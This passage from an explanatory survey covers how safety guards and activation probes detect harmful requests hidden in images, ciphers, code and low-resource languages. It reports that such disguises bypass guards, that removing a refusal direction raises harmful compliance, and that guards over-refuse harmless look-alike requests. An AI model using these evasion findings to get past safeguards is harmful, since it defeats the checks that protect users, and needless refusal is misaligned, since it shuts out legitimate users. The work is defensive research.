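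Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the harm gap, take no position on whether a model should refuse disguised text that few legitimate users send. Refusing is much harder to justify for languages the guard reads poorly, because it would shut out the people who speak them. Blocking text the guard can't read also doesn't stop metaphors, riddles or the hidden messages in Ball and colleagues' proof, all of which can look like ordinary language.

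Another option is to translate the input before the guard checks it. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the protected model to transcribe text in images and restate encoded requests in plain language. The guard could then rely on the protected model to read these formats.

Transcription greatly increased the share of image-based attacks the guards blocked, but the increase in harmless image requests blocked varied by guard. WildGuard went from blocking 9% of attacks to 92%, and from 0% of harmless requests to 69%. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and only 9 points more of the harmless requests.

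An attacker who could choose among eleven disguises still succeeded on 66% of requests against one target with the best guard alone, and on 68% with the best combination of guard and decoding. When the guard also checked the undecoded text, success fell to between 43% and 69% across the guards and two targets, but most of the guards then caused 83% to 91% of harmless requests to be refused. The researchers deliberately chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so these refusal rates can't be compared with Anthropic's figures for ordinary traffic.

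A guard may fail to recognise harm even in text it can read, as Sonnet did in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The guards in *Blind, Not Weak* could read program code, but they blocked only 43.4% of harmful requests wrapped in it, compared with 97.4% of the same requests in plain text.

### Reading the model's own activity

A detector can use the protected model's understanding more directly by reading its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives each activation a learned weight:

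harm score = σ(*w* · activations + *b*)

As before, σ converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. A probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

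In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks and nearly matched a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than either alone. In the final design, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system then uses both scores. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

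Probes might automatically match the comprehension of the model they protect, because they rely on the same understanding that the model needs to carry out a request. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with new ciphers. Before the models learned the ciphers, the probes did little better than chance. After the models were trained to read them, the same probes scored as high as 98.85%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of harmful from harmless exchanges. A probe that fails on a cipher the model can't read does little harm, because the model can't follow a request written in it.

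Probes can still flag harmless requests about dangerous topics. He and colleagues found that a few technical words in a harmless biology question could trigger an alarm. They reduced these false alarms by requiring signs of harm in several parts of the text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than earlier probes.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a more severe failure, in which a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests. The researchers had set the probe's threshold using general collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested it on pairs of requests about the same subject. A probe may therefore be able to process every format the model can and still fail to distinguish a researcher's request from an attacker's.

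### Does refusal act on meaning?

The success of probes suggests that safety training may not need to teach refusal separately in every format a model can read, because refusal could act on a representation of meaning that all those formats share.

Studies of multiple languages partly support this. Researchers compute a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that these directions are nearly parallel across languages. The models' safety training worked poorly in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests. Removing the English refusal direction raised this to 87%, so the model's refusals in Yoruba evidently depended on much the same mechanism as those in English.

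That mechanism works only if the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Ivanova measured how well a Qwen2.5 model separated the two internally, on a scale from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (fully distinct). The score was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. Directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir had little or no reliable effect, even on refusals in the same language. The model seems to refuse in the same way across languages but to have a much weaker signal of harm in the languages it knows least well.

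*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives further evidence that models can recognise harm without refusing. Strengthening a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of harm. In a post about the work, the researchers add that harmfulness directions can differ between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. So even in plain text, a model may not have a single representation of harm on which to base refusals.

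Some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal signal, but *HARC* found that wrapping a request in program code also suppressed the harm signal, so the model's activations resembled those for harmless prompts. This is direct evidence that a model can fail to register harm in a format it can follow. The signals partly returned as the model wrote its answer, which may help explain why detectors that monitor the answer catch attacks that the model didn't refuse.

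The evidence on ciphers is less consistent. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that probes trained only on plain text detected harm poorly in unfamiliar ciphers. The probes from He and colleagues did much better, possibly because some of their training data included disguised exchanges. Such tests can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues withdrew a result in which a probe trained on plain text appeared to work on encoded requests, because the probe had been recognizing individual requests that appeared in both plain and encoded form, rather than detecting harm.

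In the 2025 cipher study, adding one family of ciphers to the training data made probes much better at detecting harm in other families. If refusal training generalizes in the same way, developers would need to cover only enough kinds of format for the model to learn what they have in common, which is much easier than covering every format it can read. This is a guess, because detecting harm is easier than refusing it, and the study tested probes rather than the models' own refusals.
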